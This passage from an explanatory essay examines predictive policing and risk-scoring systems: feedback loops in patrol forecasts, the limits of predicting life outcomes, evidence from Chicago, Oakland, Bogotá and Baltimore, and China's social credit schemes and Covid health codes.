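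In January 2023 the Ministry of Justice also began a pilot called the Homicide Prediction Project. The ministry's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023) states that the work is "for research purposes only" and that nobody will use its assessments on individuals. The pilot was to test whether local police data improve predictions and whether newer methods improve on the ministry's existing predictors, which use logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. It was due to end on 31 December 2024.

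Documents that Statewatch obtained complicate that account. They refer to the system's "future operationalisation" and show that Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. Officials expected markers of mental illness, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power". The ministry maintains that it took police data only on people with a conviction. Both accounts could be partly right, since a convicted person may also appear in police files as a victim or witness. A pilot that affects no one's sentence can fairly be called research, but the ministry listed better risk assessment of serious crime among its aims, so officials would probably have used the new methods if they had worked.

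### How predictable lives are

All these systems assume that a person's records contain enough information to distinguish his future from that of someone similar. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of that assumption, the Fragile Families Challenge. Teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families from a long-running survey of American children born around 2000. The data covered each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and how much material hardship it faced. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half the families and kept back those of other families for the final test.

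They scored the 160 entries by comparing each model's errors with those of a guess that gave every family the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true outcome, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average among the families used for training. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting that average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. Because the formula squares the errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries. Three of the variables were about the mother, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

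The challenge is good evidence that a rich survey and the methods of the day could not predict these outcomes six years ahead. It does not prove that nothing could. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to learn what the models had missed, and divided the error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

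Y is the outcome, X is everything in the records and f is the model. The first term is the variation among people whose records are identical. For example, two children may have identical records at nine, and then one loses a parent at twelve. The second term is the gap between the model's prediction and the best prediction anyone could make from those records. This gap is large when there are too few cases to learn from. No one can work out the size of each term from forty interviews, but a stronger AI model or more cases can shrink only the second. Shrinking the first requires collecting more information about each person, which for a state means more surveillance.

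*Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers covering some six million people. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, jobs, pay and changes of address, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years better than life tables and several other statistical models did. The 78% accuracy given in news reports came from a test group in which half the people had died. If the true share were 2%, and the model were right 78% of the time about both the living and the dead, only about 7% of the people it flagged would die. The study supports the idea that detailed registers contain useful information about death, which is recorded almost perfectly and often follows illness,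 but it provides little evidence that they can be used to predict whether a healthy man of 25 will commit a robbery.

The Chicago victim model, which its makers revised in 2024, is a more recent test on a question police actually ask. Extra complexity again brought a modest gain. The full model identified 486 future victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest, while an ordinary linear formula with ten variables identified 419.

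### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person on the strength of the prediction. Their argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments and firms justify these systems by claiming that they are accurate, fair and efficient.
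2. Seven flaws recur in them, and the flaws undermine those claims.
3. The flaws come from the approach itself, so better engineering will not reliably remove them.
4. A system that fails by the standards used to justify it has no legitimate claim to decide people's futures.
5. So such a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developers can show how they have overcome the flaws.

Most of the paper's argument concerns the second premise. One flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Chicago's commanders, for example, received names but no plan. Models also predict a proxy for what officials care about, and are often used on a population unlike the one they were trained on. Social outcomes are hard to predict at all, a claim the paper bases partly on the Fragile Families results. Differences in how well a model works for different groups can't be fixed by technical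 means alone. Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes staff and time, which reduces the promised savings. Lastly, people respond to being scored, and will be less candid if candour counts against them. Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner, told Statewatch that fellow inmates had warned him against speaking openly in his OASys assessment, because admitting to problems could hurt his chances of parole.

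The third premise is the easiest to attack. Heller and colleagues largely avoided the proxy problem by predicting an outcome that hospitals must report, and their predictions matched the average risk of Black residents. Good design can remove some of the flaws. However, this solution works for predicting victims and has no equivalent for offenders, because nobody has a full record of who fires guns in Chicago and so nobody can check whether a model of future shooters is biased. The premise is much stronger for the predictions that police and courts most want to make than as a claim about all prediction, where it is weak.

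### Compared with what?

As with patrols, the fair comparison is between a model and what officials would do without one. A parole officer also relies on arrest records, may be worse at judging some groups than others, and can be fooled by a prisoner who has learned what to say. If the officer is also less accurate than the model, abolishing the score could leave people worse off.

There is evidence that police officers are often less accurate than algorithms. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Kikuchi asked a gun violence task force and a group of police analysts to name the most dangerous people in their districts. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that a simple algorithm weighted by the harm of past crimes did significantly better than either group. *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (2020) compared an automated score with a list drawn up for focused deterrence,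 in which police and community groups offer high-risk people support and warn them of the consequences of further violence. The score identified 25.8% of future shooting victims and 32.2% of future suspects, while the list identified 13% and 9.4%. The comparison is fair only if the score flagged about as many people as were on the list, since flagging more people tends to catch more future victims and suspects.

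These results show that officers' instincts are not a safe default. But they don't establish that scores lead to better decisions, because both studies compared how accurately officers and scoring tools picked names, and the harm in Chicago came from what police did with the names. A flaw in OASys can also affect thousands of assessments a week, whereas one officer's poor judgment affects only that officer's caseload. A simple formula is an alternative to both a complex model and a hunch. The ten-variable formula in Chicago was somewhat less accurate, but a defence lawyer could check it by hand.

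Judgment and prediction can also work together. READI Chicago, a voluntary programme for men at high risk of gun violence, took some referrals from an algorithm closely related to the Heller model and others from outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods. Nobody passed the men's details to the police. The men referred by outreach workers responded better overall, but the fall in serious violence came entirely from those whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk.

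## How predictions change the data they learn from

When a police force acts on a forecast, its officers record what they find in the places they were sent to, and those records go into the next forecast. How much harm this feedback loop does depends on how crimes get into the records. Police learn of reported incidents, such as most burglaries, from a victim or witness, and of discovered incidents, such as most drug possession, because an officer saw them. Officers can only discover crimes in places they visit, so the number of discovered incidents partly reflects where the police have been.

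### Two districts with nearly equal crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used an urn model from probability theory to work out how far this feedback can go. The urn holds balls in two colours, one for each district, and each ball stands for a crime the police discovered there. Every day the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only officer to the district of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Each district's chance of being patrolled is therefore proportional to the number of crimes already discovered there, and nobody records crime in the district the officer doesn't visit.

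Suppose that a visit to district A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to district B has an 11% chance. B then has 52.4% of the crime, and Ensign and colleagues assume that it should get that share of patrols. Officers make 1,000 visits a month, and the record starts with 50 crimes in each district. In the first month they visit each district 500 times and find, on average, 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. The record now has 100 crimes in A and 105 in B, so B gets 51.2% of the visits in the second month. Officers then find about 49 crimes in A and 56 in B, and B's share rises again.

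| Month | B's share of patrols if all past finds count | B's share if only last month's finds count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 57.1% |
| 13 | 55.2% | 75.8% |
| 25 | 56.8% | 90.8% |

B's share passes 52.4% and keeps going, because B's small lead counts twice. Each visit to B is slightly more likely to produce a find, and B also gets more visits. If n is the number of balls for a district and λ is its true crime rate, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from B is

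n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

when it ought to be λ_B / (λ_A + λ_B). Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the district with the higher rate gets all the patrols, with probability 1, however small the difference between the two.

The speed of the loop depends on how far back the police count finds. If they count every past find, B takes about 180 years to reach even two-thirds of the patrols. If they count only last month's finds, B's lead over A grows by 10% every month, and B has nine-tenths of the patrols in about two years. PredPol falls somewhere between these two cases, since it gives old crimes less weight and eventually drops them. Relying on recent data helps a forecast keep up with changes in crime, but it also speeds up the loop.

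If the two districts have exactly the same crime rate, B's final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting balls. Suppose the force starts with 60 finds in A and 40 in B only because it had patrolled A more. A's final share will probably be between 50% and 70%, and the police will never learn that the crime rates are equal.

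### Correcting the count

Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback by discounting crimes found where patrols are frequent. After each discovery, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose A gets 900 of the 1,000 visits and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. They record a tenth of the crimes from A, which is 9, and nine-tenths of those from B, which is 9.9. This matches the true ratio of 10 to 11, so the shares in the urn settle at the correct values.

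The police can get the same result without throwing away four-fifths of the data by giving each find less weight the more often they patrol the area, which amounts to counting finds per visit. With either method, a force can adjust its records before they enter the software, without the vendor's help, as long as it knows where its officers went.

In one test on drug data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues used the urn to divide patrols between the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents and another chosen at random. The police had recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. By that estimate, the first should have received 61% of the patrols. The uncorrected urn sent all of them there, while the corrected urn's allocation settled near 61%. The researchers also ran 300 year-long simulations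 of PredPol's own model. Without the correction, its allocations varied greatly from run to run, but with it they fluctuated around the right answer.

The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate on every visit. If they search people more aggressively in A than in B, the number of crimes found per visit will be too high in A, and adjusting for the number of visits will not fix this. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail in such cases.

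Most forces also record crimes that the public reports. These reports arrive from both districts every day, wherever the officer is, so they weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reported and discovered incidents have equal weight in the example, and people report crimes at the true rates, B ends up with 53.6% of the patrols. The error is larger when the districts differ more. If B had twice as much crime as A, it would get 73% of the patrols when it should get 67%.

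Real police data may contain far fewer discoveries than that. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures showing that victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers on the scene about 6%. If discovered incidents had a weight of 6%, B would get 52.5% of the patrols, almost exactly the right share. So the runaway loop is a serious danger for drug and traffic offences but, at least in this model, a minor one for burglary.

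### Drug arrests in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier and better-known study, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which compared police records with an estimate of drug use made without police data. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population with Oakland's demographic make-up and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

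Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police department's drug records and counted how often it would have flagged each square of the map in 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The algorithm produced this disparity without any feedback, by reproducing the pattern in the arrests.

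In a second simulation of the feedback loop, officers observed 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those extra crimes were added to the data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares climbed further and further above the rate elsewhere. But the 20% was an assumption, and nobody had measured how much extra drug crime such patrols would find in Oakland, where the police turned the technology down (Motherboard, *Minority Retort: Why Oakland Police Turned Down Predictive Policing*).

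Critics objected that people don't necessarily commit drug crimes where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It added that the feedback loop would make the data unrepresentative even if they started out representative. HRDAG is right about the loop, but a better objection is that PredPol says it does not use drug offences or arrests at all. The Oakland study is therefore a strong argument against using this software for drug crime, a use the company also seems to reject.

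### Using only reported crimes

PredPol's makers and HunchLab's developers both defended their products by saying they relied on crimes reported by victims. In the urn model, excluding incidents discovered by patrols does stop patrols from influencing the forecast. Each district then gets patrols in proportion to its reports, but that proportion is right only if people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime.

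Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how predictions are affected when victims in some districts report crime less often than victims in others. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across all 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted some to match its reporting rate. They fed the remaining crimes into a model similar to PredPol's and into a simple moving average of past crime.

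Both models moved predicted hot spots away from districts with a lot of crime but little reporting, and towards districts where people reported more. The test favored the PredPol-style model, because the crimes were generated by the same kind of process that the model assumes. The error therefore came from the data, and a more sophisticated model would have made it too.

Strictly speaking, this simulation shows a fixed error rather than a feedback loop, because it includes no police officers. If two districts each have 200 burglaries, and residents report 60% of them in one and 30% in the other, the first district will get two-thirds of the patrols year after year. The error would become a loop if people in the second district decided that calling the police was pointless and reported even less. That is plausible, but Akpinar and colleagues did not model it.

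Poor or Black neighbourhoods do not always report the smallest share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairings. Neighbourhood poverty was associated with reporting for simple assault, but not for robbery or aggravated assault. Each city therefore has to measure the direction of the error for itself, and few have a survey like Bogotá's. The American survey of victims provides national figures and broad ones for urban, suburban and rural areas, which can't be used to compare districts.

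A police force without a local survey can still check its own records for unusual reporting patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that groups areas with similar crime records and identifies those whose reporting differs from the rest of their group. According to the paper, such a difference is not an estimate of the crime missing from the records. A force could use it to decide where to run a survey first.

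### Three ways of mapping Baltimore

If all police records are distorted, a conventional crime map may be no better than PredPol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for Baltimore by simulating PredPol and two density maps, one using the last month of crime data and the other using at least a year.

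The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each day, the chosen method assigned officers to neighbourhoods according to the crimes known so far. The crimes that really appear in Baltimore's records for that day then took place, and officers detected some of them. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was

1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

which is 50% for one officer and 75% for two. The researchers ran each method in eight settings, 20 times each. They used 40 officers or 400, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and either detected crimes alone or detected crimes plus a random 40% of all crimes, to represent reports from the public.

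PredPol performed best on average. Its patrols detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings, and in six it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in the number of patrols relative to crime. But it tended to get worse over time.

| Settings, out of eight, in which bias grew | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
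| Racial gap in patrols relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of patrols | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings. Based on the urn model, this may be because a longer memory slows the feedback loop. The one-year map weights old and new crimes equally, whereas PredPol gives new crimes more weight.

The racial gap sometimes shrank, but Semsar and colleagues don't consider this an improvement. In every such case, patrols were at first concentrated in neighbourhoods of one race and were drifting towards those of the other. This drift would eventually open a gap in the opposite direction, though 300 days may have been too short to show it. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it included all crimes, they drifted towards White ones in most settings,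 contrary to what most people would expect after Oakland.

The comparison between methods is useful, but the simulation probably exaggerates the feedback loop. It assumes that an officer detects half of all the crime in a neighbourhood, which is implausibly high. Even in Plainfield's predicted boxes, patrols would almost never have seen a crime begin. The simulation also assumes that people report crime equally everywhere and that patrols don't deter crime.

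Real crime also shifted around Baltimore during the 300 days, so patrols would have shifted even without feedback. None of the eight settings separated the two effects by giving the models a complete record of crime, regardless of where officers were. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier simulation, by Chapman and others in 2022, that included such a test. When PredPol's model worked on randomly scattered crimes and police went to the ten highest-ranked areas, hot spots appeared within 48 days, but none formed once the researchers removed the feedback.

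### What police forces have measured

Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible, but testing whether officers behave as the simulations assume requires data from real patrols. The evidence most often cited against the Oakland study is Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, two of whose three authors co-founded PredPol. The paper compares arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days when officers had the algorithm's map with arrests on days when they had an analyst's map.

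The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two kinds of day. Total arrests in the three police divisions did not rise, but arrests inside the predicted boxes roughly doubled, from 33 to 61 in one division, 34 to 57 in another and 102 to 208 in the third. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes, where arrests per reported crime were about the same or lower.

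The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the analysts' boxes and the algorithm's. In Southwest division, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a real difference that the trial was too small to confirm.

The result shows only that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not noticeably change who got arrested. It does not show that the arrests were fair, since police may have been equally biased on both kinds of day, and it leaves out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial also could not have detected a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random in the same streets, so the analysts could later use whatever officers recorded on algorithm days, and any loop would have affected both maps. In addition, the software used reported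 burglaries and vehicle crimes, for which the urn model predicts little feedback. The Los Angeles and Oakland results therefore don't contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues themselves write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that officers pursue at their discretion.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the loop in a working system. An unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people used PredPol to choose 24 boxes per district for officers to patrol each shift. On 20 November 2019 it added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in the forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating boxes the old way but didn't send them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that were never sent to them.

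Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents for every 1,000 boxes that officers received, with no sign that it moved to neighboring areas. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence for this was weaker. The racial gap in arrests for serious violence widened because police arrested fewer White people. The gap also widened for traffic incidents, apparently because police arrested more Black people.

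Patrols reduce the number of burglaries that victims report by preventing some, and they probably increase the number of traffic offences that officers notice. If a force used both kinds of record in its forecasts, the burglary data would tend to send patrols elsewhere and the traffic data would tend to keep them where they were. The jurisdiction Jabri studied did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts, so the results support the claim that patrols generate records, but not the claim that those records bring the patrols back, which a runaway loop also requires. Neither Jabri nor Brantingham and colleagues followed a police force through years of retraining on discovered crime, which is the case the urn model describes.

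### Predictions that alter their own targets

The same problem arises well beyond policing. Machine-learning researchers speak of performative prediction when acting on a model's predictions changes the data that later versions of the model will learn from. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, review 84 works on the subject and give the basic formula:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

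Here θ is the model's settings, z is a case, and ℓ is the model's error on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model, and PR, the performative risk, is the model's average error on those cases. In ordinary machine learning D is fixed, just as a forecast does not change tomorrow's weather. Here D depends on θ, so a model can achieve a low error either by describing the world well or by changing what gets recorded until the records match its predictions.

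In the urn model, once every patrol goes to district B, every discovered crime comes from there, so a forecast that the next discovered crime will be in district B has zero measured error. Yet nearly half of the crime happens in district A, where no patrol is present to see it.

Pagan and colleagues, as described by Fybish and Susnjak, classify feedback loops by what the decision changes. Baumann (2025) uses a classification of this kind in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* to explain how bias can grow over time. One system can contain several of these loops at once.

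| Loop | What the decision changes | A possible case in criminal justice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which groups appear in the data, and how often | Police stop visiting a district and its offenders vanish from the records |
| Individual | The person | A man held before trial loses his job and becomes more likely to offend |
| Feature | A recorded fact that the model uses | A high score leads to an arrest, which raises the score |
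| Model | Which cases are available for training | A parole board never learns how the men it refused would have behaved |
| Outcome | The event being predicted | A patrol deters a burglary |
| Adversarial | How people present themselves | A prisoner hides a problem from his assessor |

A feedback loop can make a prediction come true or prevent it from coming true. In Fybish and Susnjak's medical examples, doctors may withdraw treatment from a patient whom a model expects to die, causing the death and making the model look accurate. A hospital may also give extra care to a patient whom a model expects to return. If that care prevents the return, the model will look wrong even though its prediction helped the patient.

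Police forecasts have the same problem when patrols work. If a square would have had ten burglaries and patrols prevent four, police record six, and a square with seven now ranks higher. This loop corrects some of the concentration of patrols that the urn model predicts, because patrols move on when recorded crime falls. But the forecast for the first square looks too high, and a force that retrains its model on these records will underestimate the risk there once the patrols have gone.

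A feedback loop can also reduce error. If a force counts finds per visit, as Ensign and colleagues' correction in effect does, each extra patrol improves its estimate of crime in that district. To improve its estimate for the other district, the force has to keep sending a few patrols to places that the forecast ranks low. It also has to leave some high-ranking squares without extra patrols to learn what happens there without them. Jabri could make that comparison only because the software happened to keep calculating squares that nobody used.

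Few forces seem to be making checks of this kind. British police guidance tells forces to check for racial disparities when they evaluate AI tools. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidance offers little advice on how to do so, and that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

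## Social scoring by governments

China's social credit system is the best-known case of social scoring. Unlike a police forecast, it mostly consists of records of what people and companies have already done, and it gives individuals no single national score. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from the German research institute MERICS, describes a "system of systems" and says that an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan. According to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025), a guideline that the Communist Party and the State Council issued in March 2025 did not create one either.

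### What the system contains

*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI of a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, divides Chinese credit schemes into four types. Only the commercial scores, which companies run outside the official system, depend on prediction.

| Type | What goes in | Main consequence | Is it a forecast? |
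|---|---|---|---|
| Court and agency blacklists | Unpaid court debts, serious violations of law | Limits on travel, jobs and finance | No |
| Central bank credit register | Loans and repayments | Lenders see the record | No, though lenders can use it to make one |
| Commercial scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit | Customers' data | Perks from businesses | Yes, of creditworthiness |
| City points schemes | Good and bad conduct | Perks and, in some places, penalties | No |

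The blacklists have the harshest effects on individuals. Most people on them are "judgment defaulters", who can pay a court-ordered debt or fine but refuse to. In the government's 28 model cities, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to about 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for judgment defaulters.

Many countries pursue people who won't pay their debts, but China's system is unusual for its joint penalties, in which an offence recorded by one agency leads to restrictions from many others. Officials summarise the principle as "once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". Offenders' names are also public. Von Blomberg and Yu, who study the system as regulation through reputation, point out that the government lists publication itself as a punishment, separate from losing subsidies or access to a market.

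Joint penalties can spread beyond the original offence. Some schools refused places to children whose parents were on the debtor list. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin.

Companies face a separate set of ratings. The tax authority grades them A, B, M, C or D, and customs has used five tiers since April 2026, according to Zhou in *China Customs Compliance Alert*. A company on the tax office's "redlist" of trustworthy firms loses its place if customs blacklists it. CMS, an international law firm, says companies have no unified score yet but should expect one. In April 2026 the State Council published a plan to build a common evaluation of company credit, partly to help small firms borrow, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026).

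### Why it predicts so little

Chaoyang Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026), a regulation for a city in Liaoning province, China, defines social credit as compliance with legal and contractual duties. At national level, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, limits what may go into a credit record. *关于《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》的说明*, the NDRC's notes to its 2025 catalogue, lists 13 kinds of information, mostly facts about the past, including court judgments, administrative decisions, professional titles and awards for honesty.

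MERICS also found the technology far more basic than its reputation. Officials in the model cities often relied on Excel sheets and the messaging app WeChat. The cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident, and some agencies shared only 10–25% of their blacklist records with the central database. Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and red-light offences out of its scores. These findings are more than five years old, so data sharing has probably improved, but better sharing would give officials a fuller record of past conduct without predicting future conduct.

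A record can still work as a rough prediction. Companies with low ratings face more inspections, which makes most sense if officials expect past offenders to break the rules again. But no one estimates a probability, so precision and recall are the wrong measures of error. The possible problems are false or trivial entries and disproportionate penalties. One person who owed less than 600 yuan, under $100, was on the same list as people and firms with enormous debts. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid patient. In a Chinese newspaper survey that MERICS cites, 83.9% of respondents feared being on a blacklist without knowing it.

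### Rules without a law

China still governs its social credit system mainly through policy documents. The government published a draft law for comment in November 2022. NPC Observer, a site that tracks China's legislature, listed the law as not yet enacted in January 2026 on its page *Social Credit System Development Law*, and CMS had found no further news of it by April. The draft would fine officials who broke its rules, but it would not create a common scoring system even for companies.

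In place of a law, the NDRC and the central bank issue national lists of records and penalties. According to NDRC's *关于《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的说明*, the 2025 penalty list has 14 measures, including limits on holding certain posts, spending, leaving the country and continuing in education. Agencies may not create harsher ones unless a law or a central policy document allows it. The list therefore restrains local officials much more than national leaders, who can add a penalty by issuing a policy. The 2026 editions still had 13 kinds of record and 14 penalties, according to GMT8 Press' *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (2026).

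It has also become easier to get off a list. The NDRC's *信用修复管理办法*, rules on "credit repair" in force since 1 April 2026, give people and companies the right to apply for repair once they have corrected the misconduct, unless a law or central policy rules it out. After a repair, official websites must stop publishing the record and agencies must lift the related penalties. For companies, CMS reports that the most serious entries stay public for one to three years and the least serious are usually not published. The central bank made a similar concession on its register, which covers 1.16 billion people. Yicai Global's *China to Go Ahead With One-Off Personal Credit Reset for Small Defaults* reported that the bank would hide overdue loans of up to 10,000 yuan, run up since 2020, if borrowers repaid them in full by the end of March 2026.

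The latest change is a national list of more than 200 benefits for people and organisations that government bodies recognise as trustworthy, which the NDRC and the central bank published in November 2026 (Wei, 2026, *事关守信激励措施 两部门作出部署*). Government departments can offer honours, faster paperwork and fewer inspections, while airlines, financial companies and internet platforms provide easier boarding, financial services and membership perks. The list covers 25 categories of recipient, according to *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. MERICS found in 2021 that private technology companies were shut out of the official system, so their role in the new list extends official credit further into daily life.

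Rewards are milder than blacklists, but they can pressure people if they affect something people need. In Xiamen, residents can use a personal credit score to get hospital treatment without paying a deposit or queuing repeatedly to settle bills. By July 2026, 999,000 people had activated the service at 67 public hospitals, according to Fujian Daily's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026). Patients who don't qualify lose nothing they had before, but they would be at a disadvantage if hospitals came to treat payment in advance as the exception.

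### The rules of Meritown

The most detailed evidence about a points scheme comes from a county-level city of one million people in north-east China, which Liu and Rona-Tas call "Meritown". Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have such schemes, and Meritown's covers the widest range of behaviour. Stanford SCCEI describes it as a national model. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed the city's 2019 scoring regulation and 45 other policy documents, and checked the rules against databases of Chinese law. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed life in three communities and held more than 100 interviews with residents and officials.

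Every adult starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on a scale from AAA to D. The regulation has 124 rules that reward conduct and 265 that punish it. People with the top grade get benefits such as cheaper heating, while those with a D face police monitoring. Banks and the traffic police supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday behaviour, such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal online.

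The scheme lets very different acts offset each other. A person who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can regain them through 300 hours of volunteering. The points table doesn't take intent and circumstances into account, as a court would. For 71 severe offences, the city lowers a person's grade at once, so a conviction for drunk driving takes someone from AAA to B.

Political conduct makes up 25% of the severe offences, more than any other category. Two-thirds of the political offences involve petitioning the local government, a legal act that local officials often discourage. This is the study's strongest evidence that a points scheme can serve as political control. Existing law already covers 66% of the punishable acts and 83% of the severe ones, so for these the scheme adds a second penalty. The remaining rules allow officials to punish conduct that no law forbids and to quickly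 change which acts gain or lose points. During the pandemic, the city began deducting 10 points for not wearing a mask and adding 100 for helping with disease control.

Government employees had the most to gain, but they were also the most closely watched. They could earn points in more ways than ordinary residents, who relied mostly on volunteering, which earned two points for ten hours. Government workers could also lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public, and they had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. Teachers lost 20 points for private tutoring.

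The rules were least favorable to rural residents, who faced 28% of the penalties and had 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. These figures presumably cover only rules aimed at particular groups, because 81% of all rewards and 67% of all penalties apply to everyone. They also count rules rather than points, so a villager who rarely breaks a rule may still have a good score.

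Meritown differs from the city schemes MERICS describes, which are generally voluntary and in which people with low scores miss out only on minor perks. MERICS also reports that the central government banned punishments for low scores. The Meritown and MERICS accounts are compatible if Meritown is an extreme case, as its unusually wide scope suggests. National rules now bar agencies from adding information outside the official catalogue to credit records, but they allow supplementary local catalogues, which could give cities some room to keep their own rules.

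### Public support

Surveys have found that most Chinese people approve of social credit. In *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019), the political scientist Genia Kostka reported that 80% of 2,209 people surveyed online approved and about 1% disapproved. But most respondents knew social credit through commercial scores, and only 7% knew that they were part of a local government scheme. They may therefore have been approving mainly of commercial apps that waived deposits. Some may also have hesitated to criticise a government policy.

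Support for social credit falls when people learn about its repressive uses. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 college students in three Chinese regions. Students who read about the system's potential for repression supported it significantly less than students who did not. Reading about its benefits for social order did not raise support, probably because students had already heard that argument. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive. Students are not typical of the population, but the experiment makes it hard to treat the 80% figure as informed consent.

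### Red codes for bank customers

China's Covid health codes were separate from social credit and affected people's lives much more immediately. Hangzhou introduced them in February 2020 through Alipay, Alibaba's payment app, and other cities soon followed. The software assigned each person a colour based on information such as their travel, contacts and reported symptoms. People with a green code could move freely. In Hangzhou's original scheme, a yellow code meant up to seven days of isolation and a red code meant 14. Guards at stations, shops and housing compounds checked the colours, so a change of code could confine someone without a visit from the police.

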